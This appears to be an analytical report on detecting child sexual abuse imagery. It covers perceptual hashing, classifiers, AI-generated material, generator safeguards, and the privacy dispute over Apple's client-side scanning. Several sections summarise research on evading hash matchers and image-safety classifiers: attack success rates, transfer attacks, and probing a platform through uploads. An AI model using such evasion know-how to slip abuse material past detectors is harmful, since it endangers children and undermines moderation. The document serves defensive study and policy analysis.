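Evasion is usually easier than forging a match, because the attacker only has to move an image's fingerprint far enough from the listed one, rather than reach a particular fingerprint. In black-box tests by Madden and colleagues, the most successful attack evaded PhotoDNA in 92% of trials, NeuralHash in 28% and PDQ in 1%. They describe all three as notably robust, which is fair for PDQ but hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA figure. An earlier, more patient black-box attack on PDQ, which used up to 8 million queries, succeeded 73% of the time. With white-box access, Deryck and colleagues found it easy to make PhotoDNA miss images that looked the same as the original.

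Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of the bits in each hash at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from repeated queries. Flipping a tenth of the bits cut the highest attack success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. But it also adds noise to comparisons where there is no attack. In a 256-bit hash, about 26 bits would differ even for a perfect copy, so a match threshold of 40 bits would leave only about 14 for ordinary changes to the picture.

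Other researchers want guarantees that don't depend on which attacks they tested. For CertPHash (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained hash networks so that software could prove that no sufficiently small change to an image would make them miss a copy. But platforms have to adopt a new hash function to use this method, and list-keepers have to recompute their lists.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) introduced DualShield, which works with existing learned hashes and has two parts. The first, randomised smoothing, runs when an upload arrives. It adds slight random noise to the upload and the reference image, compares them, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. The second, hardening, happens before an image is published. The owner adds a faint pattern that makes later copies match more securely, and publishes only that version.

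Sun and colleagues tested eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, SSCD and two CertPHash models, on three sets of images. Their white-box attackers knew both the hash and the defence. The table shows the average share of attacks that evaded detection.

| Protection | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | Not comparable |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
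| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Attack success rates varied widely around the averages. With both defences, white-box attacks still evaded one hash 43.7% of the time and NeuralHash 20.6% of the time. Success also depended on how much the attacker could change the image, rising from 0.09% for the smallest changes tested to 30.8% for the largest, which also degraded the picture considerably.

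Hash lists for abuse images can't get the full benefit, because hardening works only if the defender can alter an image before anyone else has a copy, as a news agency or stock-photo library can. Offenders make and share abuse images themselves, so list-keepers see them only after they have begun to circulate. That leaves smoothing alone, with which 43.8% of white-box attacks and 18% of black-box attacks still succeed. Even smoothing would require changes to current practice, because it needs noisy versions of the reference image and platforms receive only hashes. A list-keeper could share hashes of many noisy versions of each image, but that would multiply the size of the list. Sun and colleagues say the amount of computation smoothing requires is still a problem to solve.

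### What the certificate covers

The certified radius is the size of change below which DualShield guarantees that an attacker can't turn a match into a miss. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The guarantee comes from the formula

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that come out as a match, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If $p$ is 50%, the verdict could go either way and the radius is 0. With noise of strength 0.25, to take a made-up value, and matches in at least 88.5% of comparisons, the radius is 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, including methods nobody has invented yet. Because $p$ is estimated from a sample, the guarantee comes with a confidence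 level, as in an opinion poll.

A radius of 0.3 is very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, usually scaled from 0 to 1 in this kind of work. On that scale, an attacker who changed every value equally could alter each by less than 0.001, about a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, before exceeding the radius. Saving a picture in a compressed format usually changes it more. The guarantee therefore does not cover most of the protection measured in the tests, and a better attack could reduce that protection.

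The certificate also covers only additions to the pixel values of the uploaded image. It doesn't cover geometric changes, for example, or protect against forced collisions. Attackers can also evade a certified model by making changes larger than its certified radius. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the CertPHash models had certified radii of about 0.30 and 0.13 without DualShield, but white-box attackers who could make larger changes evaded both more than 94% of the time.

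Seven of the eight hashes have the same certified radius under DualShield, 0.2993. This is probably because nearly every noisy comparison matched, and the noise level and number of samples limited the radius, so the radius is little evidence of which hash is better.

DualShield also raised the share of copies that SSCD missed after non-malicious changes from 0.5% to 23.6%, so a platform could lose more matches this way than to attackers. Hardening visibly changed the texture of images for some hashes.

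The hashes in the test also matched unrelated images far too often for abuse detection. One CertPHash model matched every unrelated pair, with or without DualShield, and the other matched almost 6% of them. Without these two models, the average white-box success rate under DualShield rises from 11.8% to about 16%. HybridHash matched 0.3% of unrelated pairs, so a harmless upload would match about 3,000 entries on a list of a million. The rest scored 0.0%, but because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, the true rates could be nearly 0.05%. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that a service with millions of entries needs a rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. A platform would probably have to set stricter thresholds than the ones Sun and colleagues tested, which would make evasion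 easier.

### Attacks on classifiers

Image-safety classifiers are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer note that such changes seem to fool nearly all models that work from raw pixels. A CSAM classifier is the same kind of network trained on different images, so there is no reason to expect it to be immune.

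Little is known about how vulnerable each product is. Published attack research has concentrated on hashes, partly because outsiders can run hash functions on lawful pictures. Measuring how easily someone could evade a CSAM classifier faces the same legal barrier as measuring its recall. Developers could legally test for forged flags and publish the results, because the test needs only harmless pictures. Anyone has white-box access to open models such as ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard.

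Keeping a classifier's weights secret helps less if it is built on a public network, as many are. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forced collisions made against one neural network could also work on others with a different design. If the same is true of safety classifiers, an attacker could prepare an image on a public model and upload it once.

Forged flags are probably less dangerous with a classifier than with a hash matcher. If someone alters a holiday photograph so that it scores 0.97, the reviewer sees a holiday photograph and knows that classifiers make mistakes. Unlike a hash match, the score doesn't link the picture to a known child or a police file, so the reviewer has much less reason to doubt what the picture seems to show. Evasion is more serious, because new abuse images aren't on any hash list and the classifier may be the only automated check that could catch them.

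### Who can run the detector, and who can repair it

Attackers can run the main hash functions undetected because PDQ is open source, NeuralHash is on Apple devices, and a PhotoDNA library has leaked. An evader who has a listed image doesn't need the hash list, and can alter the image until its hash is far enough from the original's to avoid a match.

Access to CSAM classifiers is much more restricted. An outsider would have to test altered images by uploading them to a platform that uses the classifier, and each attempt with real abuse material risks a report to NCMEC and a closed account. Testing becomes safer for the attacker if the platform responds instantly and visibly to every upload. The platform should also never show users the score, because it reveals whether the last change helped. Young and colleagues similarly want extra safeguards before anyone gives the public access to detectors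 for watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify an image's origin, because attackers could use the answers to guide an attack. Checking images on users' devices would remove the advantage of restricted access, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that a design running on every phone can't stay secret.

Weaknesses in classifiers can also be quicker to fix than weaknesses in hashes. Developers can retrain a flawed classifier and release a new version, which each platform can adopt without waiting for the others. Platforms have to reset their thresholds, and developers need lawful access to suitable training images, but nobody has to recompute a hash list. The fix may not last, because a model trained to resist known attacks can still fail against a new one.

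Replacing a flawed hash function is much slower, because list-keepers have to recompute their lists. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer observe that organisations usually keep the function they first chose. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, and all of them would have to coordinate with the list-keepers to make an incompatible change. A new version does not always help, either. Apple appears to have updated NeuralHash on its computers in early 2024, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found about as many collisions in the new version as in the old one.

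For a single altered image, however, a hash list is quicker to repair than a classifier. Once reviewers have seen the image, the list-keeper can add its hash, and every platform that updates its copy will recognise that version. Retraining a classifier on one extra image would hardly change its scores, so an image that a classifier has missed should also go onto a hash list.

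## What AI-generated images change

A hash list contains fingerprints of images that reviewers have already seen, so it can't include a picture that an AI model has just produced. Most image generators start from random noise and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits the user's request. Different starting noise puts shapes in different places, and perceptual hashes depend heavily on that layout. If an offender generates 1,000 abuse images from one request, each image is therefore new to the hash list.

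Once reviewers have judged one of those images and a list-keeper has added its hash, matching works as it does for a photograph. It will catch a resized copy of that image but not the other 999 pictures. NCMEC offers companies a list of AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that platforms were already using such lists in 2025.

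A listing catches more when people share the same picture repeatedly. In 2025, NCMEC received each distinct image about twice on average. If offenders start generating new pictures instead of trading old ones, that average will fall, and each listing will catch less. Reviewing images also takes far more work than generating them. If three reviewers each spend 30 seconds on an image, 10,000 images take 250 hours of work.

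### Fakes that start from a real photograph

Some AI-generated abuse images show people who don't exist, and others start from harmless photographs of real children, as Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) also describes offenders using AI to sharpen existing low-resolution abuse images. A sharpened copy should usually still match the original's perceptual hash, because it has the same layout and most perceptual hash functions begin by shrinking the image.

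Images of entirely new scenes won't match any hash on a list. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted, and the images have circulated widely. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained image models on those pictures and share the models for free. Every picture of her that such a model produces is new, so no one can add its hash to a list in advance.

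Listing a fake may even create a false match. "Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. If the app changes only part of a child's school photograph, the fake may keep the original's background, pose and lighting. The original could then fall within the match threshold of the listed fake, and the people most likely to upload it are the child and the child's family. A reviewer would see a clothed child and should dismiss the match, but some platforms remove matches without human review. To check for this, the list-keeper would have to compare the fake with the original, which it usually doesn't have.

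Adults face the same limit with faked intimate images. They can submit the hash of a fake to StopNCII, but have to submit another hash for each new fake.

### What the counts measure

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, and roughly 4,600 were still images. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. It announced that it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

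These figures count only items that analysts assessed after finding them or receiving reports from the public. The true total is certainly higher, because much of the material is on offenders' own computers, in closed groups or in encrypted exchanges, where the IWF can't see it. Better search methods alone could hardly explain such a steep rise in videos, and video generators improved greatly over the same period. Even so, AI-generated material is a small share of what the IWF handles.

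NCMEC's form for company reports has a box marked "Generative AI". Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it had gathered to train AI models. Such data consists largely of ordinary pictures from the web, so a report could count as AI-related without any AI-generated image in it, and the increase doesn't show how much generated abuse imagery grew.

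Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold when it scanned the data for known abuse images, and that a high percentage of the matches were false positives. It didn't give the percentage, but a loose threshold applied to billions of pictures could plausibly produce a high one. NCMEC complained that Amazon had not said where the pictures came from, so police could do little with the reports.

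A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, where a wrong match loses the developer one picture out of billions, but much less sense for reports, each of which takes up somebody's time at NCMEC. Amazon could have deleted everything that matched loosely and had people check the matches before reporting them, although checking hundreds of thousands of pictures would have been slow and grim. Companies also have a reason to over-report. "All companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something," one platform employee told Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleague Shelby Grossman.

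Runway, which makes video generators, sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). Its staff look at every flagged item and report what they confirm. Amazon's total is thousands of times larger, but the two totals don't measure how much worse Amazon's problem is, because the companies scanned different things with different thresholds, and only Runway describes a human check on everything it reports.

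NCMEC's count also leaves out some AI-generated images. Its staff told Pfefferkorn and Grossman that they receive AI-generated files from companies that haven't ticked the box identifying them as such. Ticking it was optional in 2025, and a moderator with a long queue had little reason to work out whether an image was real.

### Classifiers trained on photographs

A classifier can flag a generated image that nobody has seen before if the image resembles its training examples in the features the classifier relies on. A model trained only on photographs may have learned to rely partly on features that cameras produce, such as grain, motion blur and harsh flash, as well as on what the pictures show. Generated images may lack those features or have others, such as unnaturally smooth skin, so the classifier may miss them.

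In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested five existing safety classifiers and three general models that accept images and text on about 10,000 real-world and AI-generated images. People had labeled each image safe or unsafe under 11 categories, including sexual, violent and hateful content. The classifiers did worse on the AI-generated images, which Qu and colleagues attribute to differences in quality, style and layout.

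The result applies to the generators of that time, whose pictures often looked like digital paintings. The IWF now says the AI material it sees is often indistinguishable from photographs. If so, a classifier trained on photographs should have less trouble with it, because the difference Qu and colleagues measured has shrunk. The study also used no CSAM, for the usual legal reason, so it is only indirect evidence about CSAM classifiers.

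A couple of the companies that Pfefferkorn and Grossman interviewed said that existing classifiers detect AI-generated CSAM about as well as they detect other CSAM. Interviewees also said that results vary between tools and tend to get worse when the picture is less photorealistic. These are impressions from a few companies in 2025, and a company that sees mainly the images its classifier flags will have trouble noticing the ones it misses.

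So the weak point may now be drawings and other stylised pictures. SafetyKit found that OpenAI's new classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is encouraging. But that isn't the classifier's recall on AI-generated material, because people can draw such pictures by hand and many AI-generated images look like photographs. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags. This figure is more relevant, and it would be hard to explain if the classifier failed badly on generated pictures, but it doesn't separate them from photographs that users uploaded.

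A buyer would want recall for each kind of image, measured on the same scale. Tech Policy Press lists the miss rate on AI-generated CSAM among the things that a platform's engineers typically can't find out about a commercial classifier. Overall recall can look good even when that miss rate is high. If a test set contains 950 photographs and 50 generated images, a classifier that finds 90% of the photographs but only 40% of the generated images has an overall recall of 87.5%.

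Generated images remove one difficulty, because a wholly synthetic person has no date of birth and a classifier or reviewer has only an apparent age to judge.

### Whether there is a child to find

When police receive an abuse image that nobody has seen before, they need to know whether it shows a child who is still being abused. If it is a photograph, background details such as a wall socket or a school badge may help them find the child. If a computer generated the whole scene, the hours spent investigating those details are wasted, and another child may wait longer for help.

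The IWF says its experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. They can do this for children like Olivia, whose images they have seen for years, but not for children nobody at the hotline knows, who are the ones investigators most need to find.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's classifier gives a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated, and OpenAI says it is the first broadly available classifier to do so. The signal could save moderators some very unpleasant work. Most of the people Pfefferkorn and Grossman interviewed thought in 2025 that the AI material they saw still had obvious signs of its origin, but one company that did label its reports said it relied on people to decide whether material was AI-generated. Looking longer at these images can be hard on reviewers, because interviewees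 generally found them worse than other abuse images, and one described "nightmarescape" content.

If a platform labels a photograph of real abuse as AI-generated, an officer may give the report low priority while the abuse continues. This is a much worse mistake than labeling a generated image as real, which wastes investigators' time.

Even when the signal is quite accurate, many of the images it marks as AI-generated can be real photographs. Suppose a platform finds 1,000 new abuse images, 900 photographs and 100 generated, and the signal correctly classifies about 95% of each kind. It would correctly mark 95 generated images and wrongly mark 45 photographs, so about a third of the images marked as AI-generated would show real children. If half of the images were generated, only 5% of the marked ones would be photographs. As long as generated images are a small share of the total, police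 can't safely use such a label to set a report aside.

Correctly labeling an image as AI-generated doesn't rule out harm to a real child either. In a Romanian case that the IWF describes, a high school student used deepfake software to "undress" pictures of 11 classmates. No camera recorded any abuse, but the 11 children needed help and the student had to be stopped. According to Pfefferkorn, one platform employee said it was extremely difficult, even with much effort, to tell whether a picture was wholly synthetic or based on a real child.

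The single "Generative AI" box on the form can't express these differences. It can already mean several things, and the STOP CSAM Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2025, could make it vaguer. The bill would require platforms to indicate, where the information is reasonably available, whether software created or altered all or part of an image. Pfefferkorn points out that this seems to include brightening a photograph. A ticked box could then mean that the child is invented or that someone slightly edited a photograph of a child who is being abused today.

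The bill would also let the government fine a platform $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly omitting the information or knowingly submitting false information. Pfefferkorn expects that platforms might respond by ticking the box more often and adding a disclaimer that the label is a guess. A ticked box would then be less informative to investigators.

Marks that generators add to their own output give firmer evidence in some cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin that travels with it, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the picture itself. Such a mark shows that a particular company's tool produced the file, but the scene may still be real, because the tool may have edited a photograph. The lack of a mark is even weaker evidence, since many generators add none.

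### Screening the training data

Companies that build image generators can use hashes and classifiers before the generator produces an abuse image, starting with its training data. The best-known check of such data is David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator.

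Thiel couldn't lawfully look at the images he was searching for. He began with the entries that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be unsafe, and had the linked images compared with lists of known CSAM using PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes. This found many hundreds of known images. He then used classifiers and searched for the entries with embeddings closest to those of the confirmed matches to find further candidates. Outside organisations with lawful access checked these candidates.

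He identified 3,226 suspected entries, many of which those organisations confirmed. That is fewer than one in a million links, but the count is a minimum because he closely examined only part of the collection and many old links no longer worked. Hash matching found a few hundred near-certain examples, which he used to decide where in the collection to look for images that were on no list.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, with 2,236 links removed after comparing the collection with lists from the IWF and other organisations. The cleanup did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original dataset, and copies of those models were on many private computers.

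Removing known CSAM from training data doesn't guarantee a safe generator. The IWF warns that a model that can depict both children and sexual activity can combine the two unless safeguards prevent it. This is a reason to remove adult pornography as well. McDowell says that Runway uses hash matching, child safety classifiers and language models to keep sexual content of both minors and adults out of its training data. Hash matching against CSAM lists would catch only a small part of this content, because lawful pornography isn't on those lists.

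### Screening requests and results

After releasing an image generator, a company can check what users put in and what comes out, but hash matching helps only with the images users upload. Runway compares every upload with lists of known CSAM and runs a CSAM classifier to catch new material. OpenAI says it matches uploads against a library from Thorn and against images its own child safety team has flagged. With its own list, the company can block repeat uploads of an image the same day its staff confirm it, without waiting for an outside organization to add it to a list.

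Classifiers have to cover the images that hash matching misses. OpenAI describes several checks for ChatGPT Images 2.5. A language model first assesses the written request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. A second model, which can reason about images and text together, then examines everything that goes into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it.

Assessing text and image together matters because each can be harmless alone. A holiday photograph of a woman in a swimsuit and an instruction to change what somebody is wearing are each unremarkable, but together they may be a request for a fake nude of a colleague.

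OpenAI tested the whole system with requests it had written to produce forbidden images. The table gives some results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release.

| Category of request | Harmless image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
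| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system blocked more than 99% of the sexual requests that didn't end in a harmless image, and about 78% of the wrongdoing requests that didn't. Sexual content is easier to define, and companies have worked on detecting it for longer.

The percentages look more precise than they are. Those for sexual requests are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, of which one got through, compared with four for the previous version. The extremism figures are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, and even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 7%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often forbidden images were shown is statistically significant, and that its automatic labels may contain errors.

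The test also doesn't isolate the image classifier, because the system blocked some requests before generating an image. All the requests were adversarial, so the results don't show how often the system refuses harmless ones. The system card gives no separate figure for sexualised images of minors. Developers can't freely test whether a model will produce such images, because a successful attempt would create illegal material. McDowell says that Runway tests its models "to the extent legally permissible". Britain has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this purpose, which the IWF welcomes.

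A company that screens requests can detect an attempt even when no image results, unlike a platform that only receives finished images. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has begun to respond to some attempts to find abusive material in ChatGPT by showing a warning, directing the user to specialist help, deleting the conversation and pausing the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

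All these checks run on the company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it at home, where nobody screens the requests or the results, and the IWF says offenders prefer such models. In one dark web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on offer, some made to depict identified victims, child actors or young sports stars. Images from these models reach other platforms as new uploads without a watermark from the generator's maker, so a classifier is the first automated check that might catch them.

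## What each method reveals about users

To find abuse images, a platform has to scan every image, including harmless ones such as family beach photographs. From hash matching, the company learns only that such a photograph isn't a near copy of anything on the list of known abuse images, while a classifier gives it an estimate of what the photograph shows.

Users lose more privacy when a person reviews their pictures. A reviewer checking a correct hash match sees a picture that analysts have already seen, but a reviewer checking a classifier flag, correct or not, may be the first stranger to see the picture. In the earlier example of a million uploads, the classifier sent reviewers about 1,000 harmless pictures, while the matcher sent about one. Many of the pictures wrongly flagged by classifiers are probably intimate or family pictures, which people would least like a stranger to see.

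A hash match is more specific than a classifier score because it ties an account to one particular picture. Making that link is the purpose of checking for CSAM, but an account that matches GIFCT's list of terrorist content might belong to a journalist or researcher with a good reason to hold the clip.

Companies don't have to keep anything about images that pass, but keeping their fingerprints lets a company check old uploads against new list entries without processing the images again. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so a billion of them would fit on a memory stick. If the company also records which account each hash came from, anyone with access to the records could take a protest photograph and find every account that had uploaded it. Stored classifier scores are sensitive because a record that someone's photograph scored 0.6 for child abuse, though only a guess, would be damaging in a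 data leak or a custody dispute.

### On the company's servers

Most companies run their checks on their own servers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Customers agree at sign-up to store or send only certain kinds of material, and the files are already on the servers, which have the computing power to check them. Checking on servers also lets a company keep its software private and look for patterns across many accounts.

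A company can check images this way only if it can read them, and hackers or dishonest employees may be able to reach readable files whether or not the company scans them. Scanning mainly adds the risk that a flag will have consequences for the user, as when police searched the Google account of Mark, the San Francisco father.

Users can't inspect these systems. A company could add a new kind of banned image to its list, and nobody outside would know unless people noticed the company removing pictures. Software that runs on phones is a little easier to examine, because researchers can take it apart.

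### On the user's device: Apple's 2021 plan

Apple's plan was meant to find known CSAM without learning anything about users who had none. It covered only photos to be uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so the software would not have checked the pictures of users who turned that service off.

Apple had no abuse images of its own and relied on hashes from NCMEC and other child safety organisations. Apple (2021) planned to use only hashes that at least two organisations, in countries with different governments, had submitted independently, so that no single government could add a picture of a banned flag, for example. Apple would then blind the list by scrambling the hashes with a secret kept on its servers. Each iPhone's operating system would include the blinded list, which the phone could use in calculations but its owner couldn't read.

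Before uploading a photograph, the phone computes the photograph's NeuralHash and compares it with the blinded list using private set intersection. This method lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In the version described in Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), only Apple, and not the user, can find out whether a photograph matched.

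The phone then uploads the photograph with a "safety voucher", which contains the NeuralHash and a visual derivative, such as a low-resolution copy. The voucher has two layers of encryption. Apple can remove the outer layer only if the photograph's hash is on the list. To remove the inner layer, Apple needs a key that the phone has split into shares using threshold secret sharing, and it gets one share from each matching voucher.

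The usual way to split a key uses simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7 and Apple needs two shares to rebuild it. The phone picks a random slope, such as 3, and places a point from the line $y=7+3x$ in each voucher: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points determine the line, and the line gives the key at $x=0$. A single point, such as (1, 10), lies on some line for every possible key, so it reveals nothing. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses the curve

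$$y=s+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_{29}x^{29}$$

where $s$ is the key and the other coefficients are random. Thirty points determine this curve, but 29 leave $s$ completely open. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes that strictly true.)

Apple could still have estimated how many matches an account had by counting the outer layers it could remove. To prevent this, the phone replaces some real vouchers with synthetic ones that contain only noise. The server can't tell the two kinds apart until the account passes the threshold.

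Apple expected to begin with a threshold of 30 matches. Once an account exceeded it, Apple could open the matching vouchers but no others. It would check the low-resolution copies in those vouchers with a second, independent hash, and then its staff would look at them. If the reviewers confirmed CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. It assumed one false match per million photographs, about 33 times the rate it had measured. If false matches were independent, a library would need nearly six million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion, so the margin was generous. But they wouldn't be quite independent, because NeuralHash is meant to give near-identical pictures the same hash. If one shot in a burst of 40 happened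 to match, most of the others probably would too. Unless the system counted such copies only once, Apple's reviewers would have to catch the mistake.

The threshold also protects some offenders. An account with 20 known abuse images would never come to Apple's attention, and neither would an account with thousands of new ones.

A CSAM classifier would fit this design badly because private set intersection tests whether a value is on a list, and a classifier has no list. Abelson and colleagues also warn that a model on users' devices is at greater risk of being copied, and that an attacker might recover some of its training data. For a CSAM classifier, those data would include images of abuse.

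### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the plan within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*. By then people had produced NeuralHash collisions, but most of the objections were about the hash list. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024), the main worry was that Apple or NCMEC could add any hash if compromised or pressured by a government. The paper also quotes Apple's explanation from August 2023 that it couldn't build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

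*CSAM-Streit* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Apple still warns people about nude pictures but doesn't check what they keep in iCloud. Two survivors, who use the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple because images of their abuse kept circulating on iCloud. Their case relied on the system that Apple had built and then shelved. In July 2026 Noël Wise, a federal judge in San Jose, dismissed it under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. She said that no existing law requires companies to look for CSAM and that lawmakers should fix the problem, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs can't file the same claims again.

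Wise acknowledged that users could lose some privacy under a law requiring companies to search. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, calls that loss "a major cost to everyone", because keeping people's files private helps keep them safe.

Apple also faces a lawsuit from West Virginia, whose Attorney General, JB McCuskey, accused it in February 2026 of knowingly allowing people to store and distribute CSAM on iCloud. The Washington Examiner's *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’* (2026) reports that the complaint faults Apple for abandoning technology that could have identified the images and for extending end-to-end encryption, which stops the company from reading users' files. *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reported in July that the case will stay in the state's courts.

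Both lawsuits use the abandoned plan against Apple. They may discourage other companies from trying private matching, because a company that never publishes a design gives its critics less to cite.

### In end-to-end encrypted messaging

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts each message and only the recipients' devices hold the keys to decrypt it, so the company's server passes on data it can't read. WhatsApp and Signal work this way. Neither a hash matcher nor a classifier works on such a server, because encrypting the same picture with two different keys produces two unrelated strings of data. The company can still act on complaints from recipients and on metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often.

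Software on the phone could still check a picture before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. In the typical design that Abelson and colleagues describe, the company installs the list on users' devices through ordinary software updates, and the devices do the matching. Likely matches then go to a server for another automatic check and perhaps to a human reviewer. The encryption remains intact, but the company receives pictures from conversations it otherwise couldn't read.

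The choice of detector matters more in an encrypted app than on a server, because each false flag takes a picture out of a private conversation. If the app carried a billion harmless pictures a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would take out a million of them, while a matcher that wrongly flagged one in a million would take out 1,000.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 includes a power to make platforms scan encrypted messages for child abuse content. According to Hawkes and colleagues, as of 2024 the government had conceded that this wasn't yet technically feasible and said it wouldn't enforce the power, but the power remained in the law.

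### The argument over who controls the list

Abelson and colleagues argue that once the scanning software is on every phone, a government could search for something else by changing the list, and only policy would prevent it. They note that the EU was already discussing terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse. They expect that courts will next be asked to block intimate images shared without consent, and after that pictures that infringe copyright. Since NCMEC also searches for missing children, they think there could be pressure to add face recognition. In countries with weaker legal limits, they expect governments to target political activists and LGBTQ content.

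The history of hash matching on servers supports part of this. The practice began with CSAM and has since spread to terrorist content, through GIFCT, and intimate images, through StopNCII. But this expansion was public and used separate lists that companies chose to adopt, so it is weak evidence that a government could secretly add an entry to a CSAM list.

Apple responded with a design that made secret changes to the list hard. It ships the same operating system worldwide, so it couldn't give a different list to one country's users or to one dissident. For each version of the system, it planned to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole encrypted list. Users could compare this with the one shown on their phones, and an auditor could confirm at Apple's premises that the list contained only hashes the required organisations had submitted.

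This audit would detect an entry added by Apple, but it wouldn't show what pictures the hashes represent. Apple accepted that a child safety organisation might submit the wrong picture, by mistake or under coercion. It relied on its reviewers to notice that the matched pictures weren't CSAM, and it promised to refuse government requests to add other material. A government would therefore need to get its picture onto two organisations' lists and also coerce Apple's reviewers. This would be difficult, but less so where governments cooperate closely or pass the same law. Abelson and colleagues also don't want privacy to depend on policy decisions such as Apple's promise to refuse.

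Some researchers have tried to replace such promises with proofs. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of check that work with existing private matching systems:

- outside groups can certify that they approve the list
- the list's operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it
- users eventually receive a notice if one of their pictures was a false match

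The second check would let a newspaper confirm that its photograph of a demonstration was not on the list. It would not find banned pictures that nobody had thought to ask about. Certification requires groups that the public trusts and that can lawfully examine abuse images, and few exist. Eventual notice would at least let wrongly flagged users complain, although it might arrive long after they had lost their accounts. Scheffler and colleagues themselves say that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

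The hash function may also need checking. Hawkes and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could hide a second purpose, such as face recognition, inside the scanning algorithm, where an audit of the hash list would miss it.

Abelson and colleagues warn of dangers beyond governments. Scanning software on a phone also gives criminals, foreign spies and controlling partners a new target, on a device that is usually less secure than a company's servers. Intelligence agencies would also have a strong incentive to infiltrate the organisations that maintain the lists. For decades, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption equipment to other governments, and used it to read their messages.

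Supporters of detection think much of this is exaggerated. *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online*, a page where the IWF, a charity, answers common objections, points out that similar technology already blocks malware, fraud and harmful websites. It also argues that every barrier reduces the circulation of abuse images, even if some offenders move elsewhere. Abelson and colleagues reply to the malware comparison that antivirus software protects the device's owner, whereas client-side scanning acts against the owner. Both points seem right, since the scanning techniques are similar but people who install antivirus software want it to detect malware on their devices.

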